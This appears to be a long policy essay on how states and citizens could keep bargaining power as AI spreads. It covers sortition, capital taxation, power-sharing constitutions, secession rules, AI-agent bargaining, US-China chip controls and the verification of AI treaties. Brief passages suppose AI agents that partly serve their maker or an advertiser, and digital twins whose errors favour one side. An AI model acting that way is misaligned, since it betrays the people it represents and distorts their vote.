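Citizens who no longer matter as taxpayers or soldiers need other ways to influence the state, and AI is already weakening one of them, writing to officials. Officials have treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this stops working once anyone can produce such letters in seconds, even if every letter comes from a real person. Agencies were already receiving fake comments before language models arrived. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to change American internet rules were fake.

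Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend deliberative channels, in which people discuss a question with each other instead of sending in separate opinions. Bullock and colleagues also consider "digital twins", AI agents that learn a person's views and speak for them on matters they have no time to follow. They suggest that people might reasonably accept a twin that represented them correctly in 99 per cent of cases. But if the errors in the other 1 per cent all favoured the same side, a company or ministry that controlled the twins could change the result of close votes. A despotic government could also stop consulting its citizens and claim that millions of them had consented through their twins.

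Carvalho prefers sortition, the choice of officials by lot, which ancient Athens used for its councils and juries. He would fill some seats in parliament and some minor offices this way. Nobody can buy a member's loyalty before the draw, and a random sample would include many people who had lost their jobs to AI. He accepts that such members would have less expertise and that voters could not remove them. Lobbyists could also approach them after the draw, and ministers can ignore them if they only advise. After 2020, the French government weakened many proposals from the country's citizens' convention on climate, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unchanged.

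### Competition policy and the ownership of capital

Competition policy is meant to keep AI companies dependent on their customers and on the law. Regulators usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, a sum also used to calculate the effective number of factions. Carvalho thinks they should also measure how much of the whole economy one person controls. Suppose an investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits, and this can happen without any single market looking concentrated.

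Carvalho expects AI companies to fight such rules with lobbying and lawsuits. A ruler could also use the rules to break up companies that criticised him and spare his friends' companies. Competition also doesn't increase workers' bargaining power, since ten rival AI companies may need no more human labour than one does.

Taxing capital more would replace the revenue the state loses when wages shrink. In the earlier example, the government collected 24 per cent of output before automation. To collect the same share afterwards, it would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 15 to 22.5 per cent. That is a moderate increase, but capital can move abroad. Carvalho warns that AI companies could shift their profits to tax havens, and that governments outside the United States would have the most trouble taxing them. Countries tried to limit such profit shifting with a 15 per cent global minimum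 tax, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of its main rules.

A tax on capital also does nothing to make the state need its citizens. If the government uses it to pay everyone an income, the state resembles an oil state, and a despotic government could stop paying its critics. Equal payments under a clear law are safer but can still be cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the annual budget.

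Broader ownership of AI companies would give people an income that doesn't pass through the government, along with votes at shareholders' meetings. Governments could hand out shares or help people buy them, but keeping ownership broad is harder. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

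## Constitutional bargains that keep rival groups in one state

A government that collects plenty of tax can still lose a province if the people there expect to be outvoted every time. If one group makes up 60 per cent of a country and everyone votes for their own group's party, the other 40 per cent can expect to stay in opposition permanently. Their leaders may decide that rebellion or secession offers more than the next election. A constitutional bargain is meant to change that calculation by guaranteeing the smaller group something it can't win by voting.

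Negotiators have to settle who takes part, what the groups will share, who will enforce the agreement, what happens to each group's weapons and whether any group may later leave. The answers depend on each other. For example, a group with no outside protector will want to keep its weapons.

### Who takes part

David Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when more groups have to approve a settlement, which gives mediators a reason to keep the talks small. But *Peace for Our Time* argues that a power-sharing deal reduces violence only among those who sign it. Disputes over the new posts can also split a rebel movement and lead to new rebellions, for example when a cabinet seat satisfies the leader but his commanders get nothing.

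Inviting every armed group, however, shows people that they can gain a ministry by forming a militia. A reasonable compromise is to invite any group that could restart the war on its own and let the others compete in elections.

The constitution also has to define the groups. Bosnia's constitution names them, so only a Bosniak, a Serb and a Croat can sit in its three-member presidency. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this discriminated against two Bosnians, one Roma and one Jewish, but by 2025 Bosnia's political parties still hadn't agreed on a new rule. Northern Ireland is more flexible, because parties there get most ministries in proportion to their seats. Members of its assembly must still register as unionist, nationalist or "other", and the votes of "others" count for less on the most sensitive issues.

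### Guaranteed places or votes across groups

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the best-known model of power-sharing, which he called consociation. All the main groups govern together, each run their own affairs as far as possible, divide seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and can each veto decisions that threaten their vital interests. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (Lijphart, 2004) also recommends proportional elections, federalism, public money for religious groups' own schools, and few or no referendums, which a majority can always win.

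Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, objects that guaranteed places harden the division they are meant to manage. If a party's seats come only from its own group, its main rival is a more extreme party from the same group, so it loses votes if it compromises. He would rather reward candidates who win votes from more than one group.

For example, a constituency might have 60 voters from the majority group and 40 from the minority. The majority splits 35 to 25 between a hardliner and a moderate. If the minority's party stands aside in return for help in another seat, and its 40 supporters back the moderate, he wins 65 to 35. Most of his votes then come from the minority, and he will lose them if he ignores it.

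Malaysia's Alliance worked this way in the 1950s. The leading Malay party faced a Malay rival and needed Chinese votes, so it formed a coalition with Chinese and Indian parties. *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014) describes how later governments redrew constituency boundaries to favour Malay voters and packed Chinese voters into fewer seats. If the constituency in the example were redrawn to have 90 majority voters and 10 minority voters, the same split among majority voters would give the hardliner about 52 votes and the moderate about 38, so the moderate would lose even with all ten minority votes. The minority decides the result only if it makes up more than a seventh of the voters.

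Nigeria's constitution requires a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in each of at least two-thirds of the states, so no one can win with votes from one region alone.

Countries rarely adopt either model. Horowitz counted 78 countries in the most conflict-prone regions that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted any durable form of power-sharing in central government, even on paper. Nine lasted more than five years, and he considers four to six reasonably successful. Majorities prefer to rule alone. They usually accept guarantees for minorities only when they themselves are weak, so they want to escape those guarantees once they recover. *The end of consociational power-sharing* (2025) adds that advocates have proposed consociations for Yemen, Syria and Ukraine, but recent civil wars have produced no new ones.

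### Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Lebanon and Belgium

| | Main agreement | Did large-scale internal violence return? | Does government still function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 1998 | No | Intermittently |
| Bosnia | 1995 | No | Poorly, with a foreign overseer |
| Lebanon | 1943, revised in 1989 | Yes, in 1958 and from 1975 to 1990 | Very poorly |
| Belgium | From 1970 | It never had a civil war | Slowly at the centre, better in the regions |

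The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people in the thirty years before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, and about 160 in the twenty years after it. But the two sides' heads of government can only hold office together, so either can bring the government down by resigning. The province lacked a working government for about two-fifths of the time between December 1999 and February 2024. Civil servants and the British government kept schools and hospitals running during those periods.

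Northern Ireland's experience partly supports Horowitz's objection. More extreme parties overtook the moderates who had made the agreement. However, the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, rose from 6 of 108 seats in 1998 to 17 of 90 in 2022, so the system didn't stop voters from leaving the two camps.

Bosnia has not returned to war, but its rival groups can block almost any national decision. The High Representative, an international official whom Bosnians do not elect, helps keep the country together and can impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. In 2025 a court sentenced Milorad Dodik, the Bosnian Serb leader, to a year in prison for defying the High Representative's decisions. The Bosnian Serb parliament responded by trying to ban the national police and courts from its territory.

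Lebanon reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian, the premiership for a Sunni Muslim and the speakership of parliament for a Shia Muslim. It also gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. The country has not held a census since 1932, when Christians had a small majority. The civil war of 1975 to 1990 killed perhaps 150,000 people. The agreement that helped end it gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, but one militia, Hezbollah, kept its weapons. Lebanon had no president from October 2022 to January 2025.

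Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election. Successive reforms had moved power to the regions, which kept governing, so ordinary people hardly noticed the delay. Horowitz nevertheless considers Belgium's deadlock as bad as Bosnia's, which seems harsh, given that Belgians have reliable public services and no prospect of war.

Deadlock does less harm where another level of government can take over, as the British government did in Northern Ireland and regional governments did in Belgium. Lebanon had nothing comparable. Its neighbours also armed rival groups, whereas Britain and Ireland worked together and foreign troops stayed in Bosnia. Four cases are too few to show how much of the difference in outcomes is due to the constitutions.

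### Does sharing power prevent war?

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. A settlement could share or divide political, territorial, military and economic power, and the more of these it covered, the more likely peace was to last. A group that loses a ministry may still have its province, its officers or its share of the oil revenue. But enemies who already trust each other may find it easier to agree on more, so a broader settlement could be a sign of a safer peace rather than its cause.

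Comparisons between countries with and without power-sharing have the opposite bias, because governments share power where they expect trouble. If power-sharing halved the risk of war everywhere, but most dangerous countries adopted it and few calm ones did, the countries that share power could still go to war more often than those that don't.

| | Risk without power-sharing | Risk with it | Countries that adopt it |
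|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous countries | 50% | 25% | 80 of 100 |
| Calm countries | 5% | 2.5% | 10 of 100 |

War then breaks out in about 23 per cent of the countries that share power and 13 per cent of those that don't. Because of what statisticians call a selection problem, comparing only these two figures would make power-sharing appear to cause war.

*Building Bridges to Peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2023) is the best recent attempt to separate the effect of power-sharing agreements from the risk of violence countries already faced when they signed. It covers more than 440 agreements from 1989 to 2020, of which 73 were comprehensive, meaning they tried to settle a whole conflict. A computer model, trained on the history of violence and about five million news articles, estimated each country's risk just before its agreement. The study then compared these countries with places that had faced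 the same predicted risk but signed nothing. Twelve months after a comprehensive agreement, violence was 20 percentage points less likely to occur and 60 per cent less intense than in the comparison cases.

That is a large effect, and violence was not already falling before the agreements, which supports a causal reading. But leaders who have secretly decided to stop fighting are more likely to sign a comprehensive deal, and newspapers may not report that decision, so the model may not account for it. The study follows each agreement for at most 18 months, too short to capture the deadlock that Horowitz describes. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of shared cabinets, because all comprehensive agreements also deal with the army or police, close to 90 per cent with human rights and nearly 70 per cent with the courts.

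In *Sharing Power, Securing Peace*, Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) found that including an ethnic group in government makes civil war less likely, and that simple comparisons understate the benefit. They drew on evidence from former colonies, where the way an empire had ruled affected which groups held power at independence, for reasons unconnected with later conflict. They also used a separate model of when governments choose to share power.

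Written rules matter less than whether politicians follow them. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, found that formal rules affect ethnic conflict mostly by getting groups to share power in practice. Mueller and Rauh describe work by Scott Gates and colleagues in which rules that restrain the government, and so protect weaker groups from abuse, were most strongly linked to less violence. A settlement should put independent courts and similar legal protections first, because they also guard against a despot.

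### Who guarantees the deal

Between 1940 and 1990, 20 per cent of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states, according to *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997). States can keep their armies after signing a peace treaty, but rebels have to give theirs up. The commitment problem is then at its worst, because the rebels can neither punish a broken promise nor survive an attack. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the armies fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather control the army and let his enemy have every seat in parliament than the reverse.

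An outside guarantor can protect both sides while they disarm. Walter argues that the guarantor's promise is credible only if it has its own interest in the country, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as soldiers stationed there. In Zimbabwe, Britain sent 1,200 Commonwealth troops to stand between the rebels' assembly points and the government's army.

In Walter's data on 41 civil wars, all six with an outside guarantee reached a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because only 17 of the wars had formal peace talks. Among those 17, the difference is still large, with successful settlements in all six wars that had a guarantee and two of the eleven that did not.

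Walter's definition of success is generous. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement, although most historians date the war's end to 1990. Sudan's 1972 settlement lasted eleven years, until the president abolished the south's self-government. In Zimbabwe, Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland in the 1980s, after the Commonwealth soldiers had left. These outside guarantees got people through the dangerous months of disarmament, but a lasting peace also needs internal protection, as Walter says.

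Guarantors may also choose wars that are about to end anyway, though later research on United Nations peacekeeping suggests that missions tend to go to the harder cases. Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård estimated in 2019 that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013, it could have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with sending none. Their estimate comes from a simulation that assumes governments would have supplied the troops. *Learning from Failure* also links UN-led mediation to a lower risk of a war restarting, but a mediator who cannot send soldiers offers much less protection than a guarantor.

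A guarantor strong enough to restrain both sides can also dominate them. Syrian troops enforced Lebanon's 1976 agreement and stayed until 2005, and for much of that time Syria had a decisive say in who governed Lebanon. Several guarantors with different interests, or a UN mission with a fixed term, would reduce this danger, though they might react more slowly to an attack.

### What happens to the weapons

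Sierra Leone's disarmament programme is one of the most admired, and peace has held since the country's civil war ended in 2002. After the war, the programme disarmed 72,490 fighters, and 63,545 of them went on to get help returning to civilian life, according to *Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration in Sierra Leone*.

In *Demobilization and Reintegration*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2007) surveyed 1,043 former fighters and found little evidence that those who took part in the demobilisation and reintegration programme did better than those who didn't. The behaviour of a fighter's unit mattered more, and members of units that had abused civilians had the most trouble winning acceptance at home.

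These results don't show that disarmament failed. Nearly everyone joined the programme, and those who stayed out may have been the people who needed it least. People also benefit when their neighbours hand in their guns, whether or not they attended a course themselves, and comparing individuals can't measure that benefit. But the country also had a large UN force and British soldiers, so the programme deserves less credit than one might infer from its numbers.

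A randomised trial in Liberia avoids the selection problem. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied about 1,100 men at high risk of returning to violence, many of them former fighters, and offered some of them farm training and supplies. More than a year later, the men offered this help spent more time farming and less on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in neighbouring Ivory Coast, especially if they were still waiting for a payment. Programmes should therefore probably pay in instalments.

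Rival groups can also merge their armies instead of disbanding them. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 agreements of this kind from 1980 to 1996 and found that peace was more likely to last when the sides carried out the military terms completely, though sides that want peace are also more likely to carry them out. The timetable is often the hardest part to agree on. In 2023 Sudan's army wanted a powerful paramilitary force to merge with it within about two years, but the force's leader wanted ten, and the two sides went to war that April.

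*Costly Concessions* (Palik, 2025) summarises research showing that about half of civil wars start again within five years. A group should therefore disarm in stages, each in return for a concession that the other side would find hard to take back, such as command of a local police force.

### Whether a group may leave

A legal right to secede could calm a minority by letting it escape mistreatment without an army, and would give the majority a reason to treat the minority well. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that constitutions should leave out such a right, because a region could threaten to leave in every quarrel over taxes, and nobody would invest in common projects.

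Suppose a region that threatens to leave would lose 10 by doing so, through lost trade and the cost of new institutions. If the central government takes 6 more from the region than it gives back, the region is still better off inside, so its threat is a bluff. If the government takes 12 more, the region would gain by leaving, so the threat is credible and the right to leave protects it from exploitation. But the government doesn't know how much the region would lose by leaving. If it thinks the figure might be 5, which is less than the 6 it takes, the bluff may succeed.

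A demanding secession procedure makes it harder to bluff about leaving. The philosopher Daniel Weinstock argued in 2001 that clear legal hurdles might discourage secession better than a constitution that doesn't mention it, since separatists can campaign either way. The Caribbean island of Nevis may leave its federation with St Kitts if two-thirds of voters agree. In 1998 about 62 per cent voted to leave, so Nevis stayed. A high threshold protects people who want to remain, but it also keeps a majority in a state it has voted to leave, which would be much more dangerous if either side had an army.

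A constitutional right to secede does not by itself prevent war. Ethiopia's constitution gives every nation in the country an unconditional right to secede, with a procedure that ends in a referendum. Yet the federal government and the region of Tigray fought a war from 2020 to 2022 that may have killed several hundred thousand people.

Canada has the most carefully developed rules on secession. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6 to 49.4 per cent, on a long question that also mentioned a new partnership with Canada. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Quebec could not leave on its own authority, but that a clear vote for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. Parliament turned the ruling into a procedure with the Clarity Act of 2000.

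Under the act, a province publishes its question, and the House of Commons then normally has 30 days to decide whether it is clear. A question that asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or that mixes independence with some other arrangement, fails. If the province votes to leave, the House decides whether the majority was clear, taking into account its size, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. The federal government may negotiate only if the House finds both the question and the majority clear. The talks must cover debts and assets, borders, the claims of Indigenous peoples and the rights of minorities. Independence also requires a constitutional amendment.

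This procedure prevents a narrow vote on a vague question from immediately breaking up the country. It also makes separatists consider that parts of Quebec might want to stay in Canada. But the act names no percentage, so the House of Commons, which represents one side of the dispute, decides what counts as a clear majority after it knows the result. Quebec passed its own law the same year, under which half the votes plus one is enough. If 52 per cent voted for independence, Quebec could therefore treat the vote as valid under its law, while the House of Commons could reject it under the federal act.

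Montenegro avoided a dispute over the required majority when it voted on independence from Serbia in 2006. The European Union persuaded both camps before the vote to accept a threshold of 55 per cent, 55.5 per cent chose independence, and Serbia accepted the result. Canada could improve its Clarity Act by setting the threshold in advance, as Montenegro did, and by letting a court or another neutral body judge whether the referendum question is clear.

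### Bargaining through AI agents

All these settlements are between a few large groups, but AI agents might let millions of people bargain with each other directly. Under the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and people have clear, enforceable rights, they will agree on whatever arrangement is worth most to them in total, whoever held the rights at the start, though the starting rights still determine who pays whom.

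Seb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that personal AI agents could bring the world much closer to these conditions. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He expects agents to reduce the costs of search, bargaining and enforcement, the same transaction costs that Hammond writes about. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, and their agent charges diesel trucks for using the street. Each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route, while an ambulance passes free. Agents could also let ten thousand residents form a coalition almost instantly and set one price for accepting a factory's pollution.

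Forethought similarly claims that AI available fairly soon could help groups find deals and hold each other to account. These AI agents would trade and make payments, whereas an AI mediator looks for a statement that people can support.

Easier communication doesn't make people honest about what they want. Suppose a developer would pay up to 1,500 to build in a street with 100 households. Of these, 99 would accept 10 each and one needs 40, so the minimums total 1,030 and a deal is possible. If each household is paid whatever it asks for, each has a reason to ask for more, and the total may exceed 1,500. Krier's solution is to pay everyone the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But the last household needs 40, and paying everyone that much would take 4,000, so the deal fails. The group can rescue it only by overruling that household, as a small government would.

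The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this problem gets worse in larger groups. In their model, everyone has a veto and only they know the lowest price they would accept, and the chance of a worthwhile deal falls towards zero as the group grows. Krier proposes charging people a fee based on the price they claim. This would discourage absurd demands, but somebody has to be able to collect the fee.

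AI agents also create new problems. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents could flood markets with offers and make prices harder to understand. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) adds that an agent may partly serve the company that built it, or an advertiser. In a divided country, each group would distrust an agent from the other side's supplier.

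Unequal power remains even if every agent is perfectly loyal. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests giving everyone a basic agent at public expense, which would make people equally good at bargaining but leave their wealth unequal. Bargaining also requires a starting set of rights, which Krier leaves to existing law and democratic politics. That is reasonable for noise and parking, but rival factions often fight over these rights themselves, such as who owns the oilfield or which court has authority over a town.

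Enforcement is the greatest obstacle. Krier proposes that agents put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have kept their promises. Donors could use escrow in a peace settlement, for example by releasing money as satellite images and inspectors confirm that each side is disarming. But a deposit of $100 million won't restrain a general who could seize a state with revenue of $2 billion a year. Better monitoring could warn a disarmed group of an attack, but the warning would be of little use unless a guarantor had troops close enough to stop it.

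Krier accepts that a state must still enforce contracts and prevent violence, and that a ruler can break a promise because no higher authority can enforce it. He hopes that public records and automatic audits would give rulers more to lose by breaking promises. That could help in a country whose courts and voters already have some power. He expects people to start using agents for small matters such as office thermostats, shared chores and parking. Those are the right places to test them, since a failed deal there does little harm.

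## Rival AI blocs and agreements between states

No higher authority can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other, so each has relied mostly on steps it can take alone. The American government has tried to stop China from getting the best AI chips, and China has begun to make its own. Other countries depend on both for chips, models or trade.

### How far the world has divided over AI

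The sharpest division is in the chip trade. Leading AI models need tens of thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because China was building up its own chip industry.

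Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The rule leaves room for small customers but stops a Chinese laboratory from renting enough computing power in any one data centre to train a leading model.

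Many governments want their own AI models. France has Mistral, the United Arab Emirates has paid for the Falcon models, and South Korea is funding several teams to build a national model. Most of these projects run on Nvidia chips, so they give a country more control over its models' output than over whether it can keep running them.

AI laws also differ between blocs. The European Union passed a general AI law in 2024, China makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator, and the United States has no comparable federal law. But a company can follow several sets of rules at once, so separate laws divide the world much less than a ban on selling chips does.

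### Two powers or many factions

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. If ten other countries split the rest equally, the effective number of factions is 1.7. By this measure, AI looks like a contest between one very strong power and one weaker one. The figures are uncertain because the data cover a small part of the world's clusters and China may hide some of its clusters.

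The International Monetary Fund speech *Cold War II?* (2023) points out that non-aligned countries now make up a larger share of world output and trade than they did in the Cold War, and can act as "connectors" between the blocs. American policy treats some of these countries as routes through which technology could leak to the rival bloc. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for many buyers with American parent companies. The same rule formally cancels a Biden-era plan to sort nearly every country into three levels of access.

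Washington is also giving its partners reasons to get AI technology from other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. Five days later, President Donald Trump said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A country that cannot host American data centres and needs a licence for American chips will probably consider Chinese chips.

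Two powers can still leave the world badly fragmented if nobody can settle disputes between them. The World Trade Organization had an appeal court whose rulings governments mostly followed, but it stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, an IMF staff note from January 2023, explains that governments now appeal unwelcome rulings "into the void", where nobody can decide the case.

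### What economic blocs would cost

The IMF's estimates vary widely because they measure different things. VoxEU's *The economic costs of fragmentation* puts the cost of trade fragmentation alone at 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output. In 2023, the IMF economists Marijn Bolhuis, Jiaqian Chen and Benjamin Kett estimated the cost in two cases within that range.

| What happens | Long-term loss of output |
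|---|---|
| Limited trade barriers, and companies adapt cheaply | 0.2% worldwide |
| The West stops trading with Russia, and stops trading high-tech goods with China | 0.3% worldwide |
| Two blocs, one around the US and EU and one around China and Russia, stop trading with each other | 2.3% worldwide |
| Severe barriers, and companies adapt at high cost | Up to 7% worldwide |
| The same, with technology also divided | 8 to 12% in some countries |

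Much of the difference depends on how easily a country can replace what it used to import. A factory loses little if it can buy a similar part at home for 10 per cent more, but it may close if nobody at home can make the part for ten years.

The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* puts the 7 per cent loss at about $7.4 trillion. This is the best-known figure, but it describes the worst case for trade, so it is a poor guide to what a dispute over chips would cost. However, the models leave out war, as well as several costs that VoxEU lists, such as fewer scientists moving between countries and governments failing to cooperate on shared problems.

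The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) still names worsening geopolitical fragmentation among the main risks to growth. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the present cost at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of world output, which is close to the bottom of the IMF's earlier range. The Forum also estimates possible losses of 6.4 per cent worldwide and 10.7 per cent in countries outside the main blocs. It calls these losses of "GDP growth", but they presumably refer to the level of output, since the world economy grows only about 3 per cent a year.

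The Forum's figures suggest that staying neutral could cost more than joining a bloc, which would push the connectors to choose. Rivals have more trade to lose than they did in the Cold War, when trade between opposing blocs made up less than 5 per cent of world trade, according to the IMF speech. This gives governments a strong reason to avoid a complete break, though Europe's close trade ties did not prevent war in 1914.

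### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Trade losses cannot replace an agreement on the technology itself. The first attempt to reach one for nuclear weapons failed within months. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the few it had only once this system was working.

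Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out the details of enforcement. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

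Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up that monopoly without a reliable way to tell whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. Both plans faced the commitment problem, because whichever side moved first had to trust the other to follow. Gromyko's plan would have been much less risky for the Americans if a working inspection system had already been in place, but the Soviets would not accept inspection without disarmament.

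The plan faced other obstacles besides the order of its steps. Stalin had already launched an all-out bomb project and may never have meant to stop it, and some historians think Baruch's terms on the veto made refusal certain. The case shows that a state is unlikely to give up a decisive weapon on trust, but it does not show that better timing would have saved the plan.

The American officials who did the groundwork had also concluded that inspectors alone could not police atomic work run by national governments, because the same plants serve peaceful and military purposes, so they wanted international ownership. The AI equivalent would be a shared laboratory with a monopoly on the largest models, which would bring back the dangers of a singleton.

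### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the strongest states. The five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb could keep their weapons and only had to promise to negotiate about disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections of their nuclear material and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

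In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, but South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, because bombs are expensive and countries under American protection, such as West Germany and Japan, had less need of them. But it did give governments a way to see that their neighbours weren't building bombs either.

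The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did very little to restrain the superpowers. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The later cuts came mostly from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty that limited their long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

A similar bargain for AI would let the United States and China keep the most powerful models while other countries accepted limits in return for access. This would reduce the number of governments that could cause a disaster, but make those two far stronger than the rest. Other countries would also be less willing to accept it than they were to accept the NPT. A country can have nuclear power without a bomb, because a power station normally uses uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. But a model that can find software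 flaws in order to repair them can also find them in order to attack. A government that gave up leading models would therefore also give up much of their economic value.

### What an AI agreement would have to verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without first telling the other and testing the model. Each would have to know where the other's chips were and what they were computing, and be reasonably sure that the other had no secret data centres.

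Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to locate chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. This can show that a chip is near Singapore and not in Shanghai. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the trusted computer.

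Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify how AI models are trained. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would give inspectors an account of the whole run. Inspectors would then check that the records from a random sample of chips matched the account. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million registered chips, a random sample of just 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10,000.

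That calculation only works for chips on the register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. China also makes chips that no foreign government can count. Export controls make counting harder in the long run because they push China to make more of its own chips, which location checks built into Nvidia's products don't cover. Trump accepts part of this argument. KJZZ quotes him as saying that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

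| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Where registered chips are | Timed replies, sales records, visits | Good if the keys stay secret |
| What registered chips are computing | Records on the chips, random checks | Promising on paper, untested between rivals |
| Whether a large secret data centre exists | Satellites, power use, informers | Fairly good |
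| Whether many small secret ones exist | Customs records, informers | Poor |

A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to hide. A site with 5,000 needs about 7 megawatts and would not stand out among ordinary factories, and a developer could link several of these. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to the Vanguard USA, so some of the necessary records may soon exist even without a treaty.

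Any limit on the size of training runs would also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a run just under the limit will produce abilities that once took eight times as much. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or regulate what models can do, which is much harder to measure from outside.

Inspection also carries risks. An inspector who can check a model may be able to steal it, and a chip that reports its location might need little change to let its maker switch it off. A government that controlled the switch could shut down another country's hospitals and banks that rely on these chips. Both sides would need to design the equipment together and share control of it.

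Existing verification methods could support a modest agreement, in which a few hidden chips would not matter much, but not yet a ban on superintelligence, where a single undetected project might be decisive. As in 1946, states would need to build and test the inspection system before giving up anything important.

### Deterrence by sabotage

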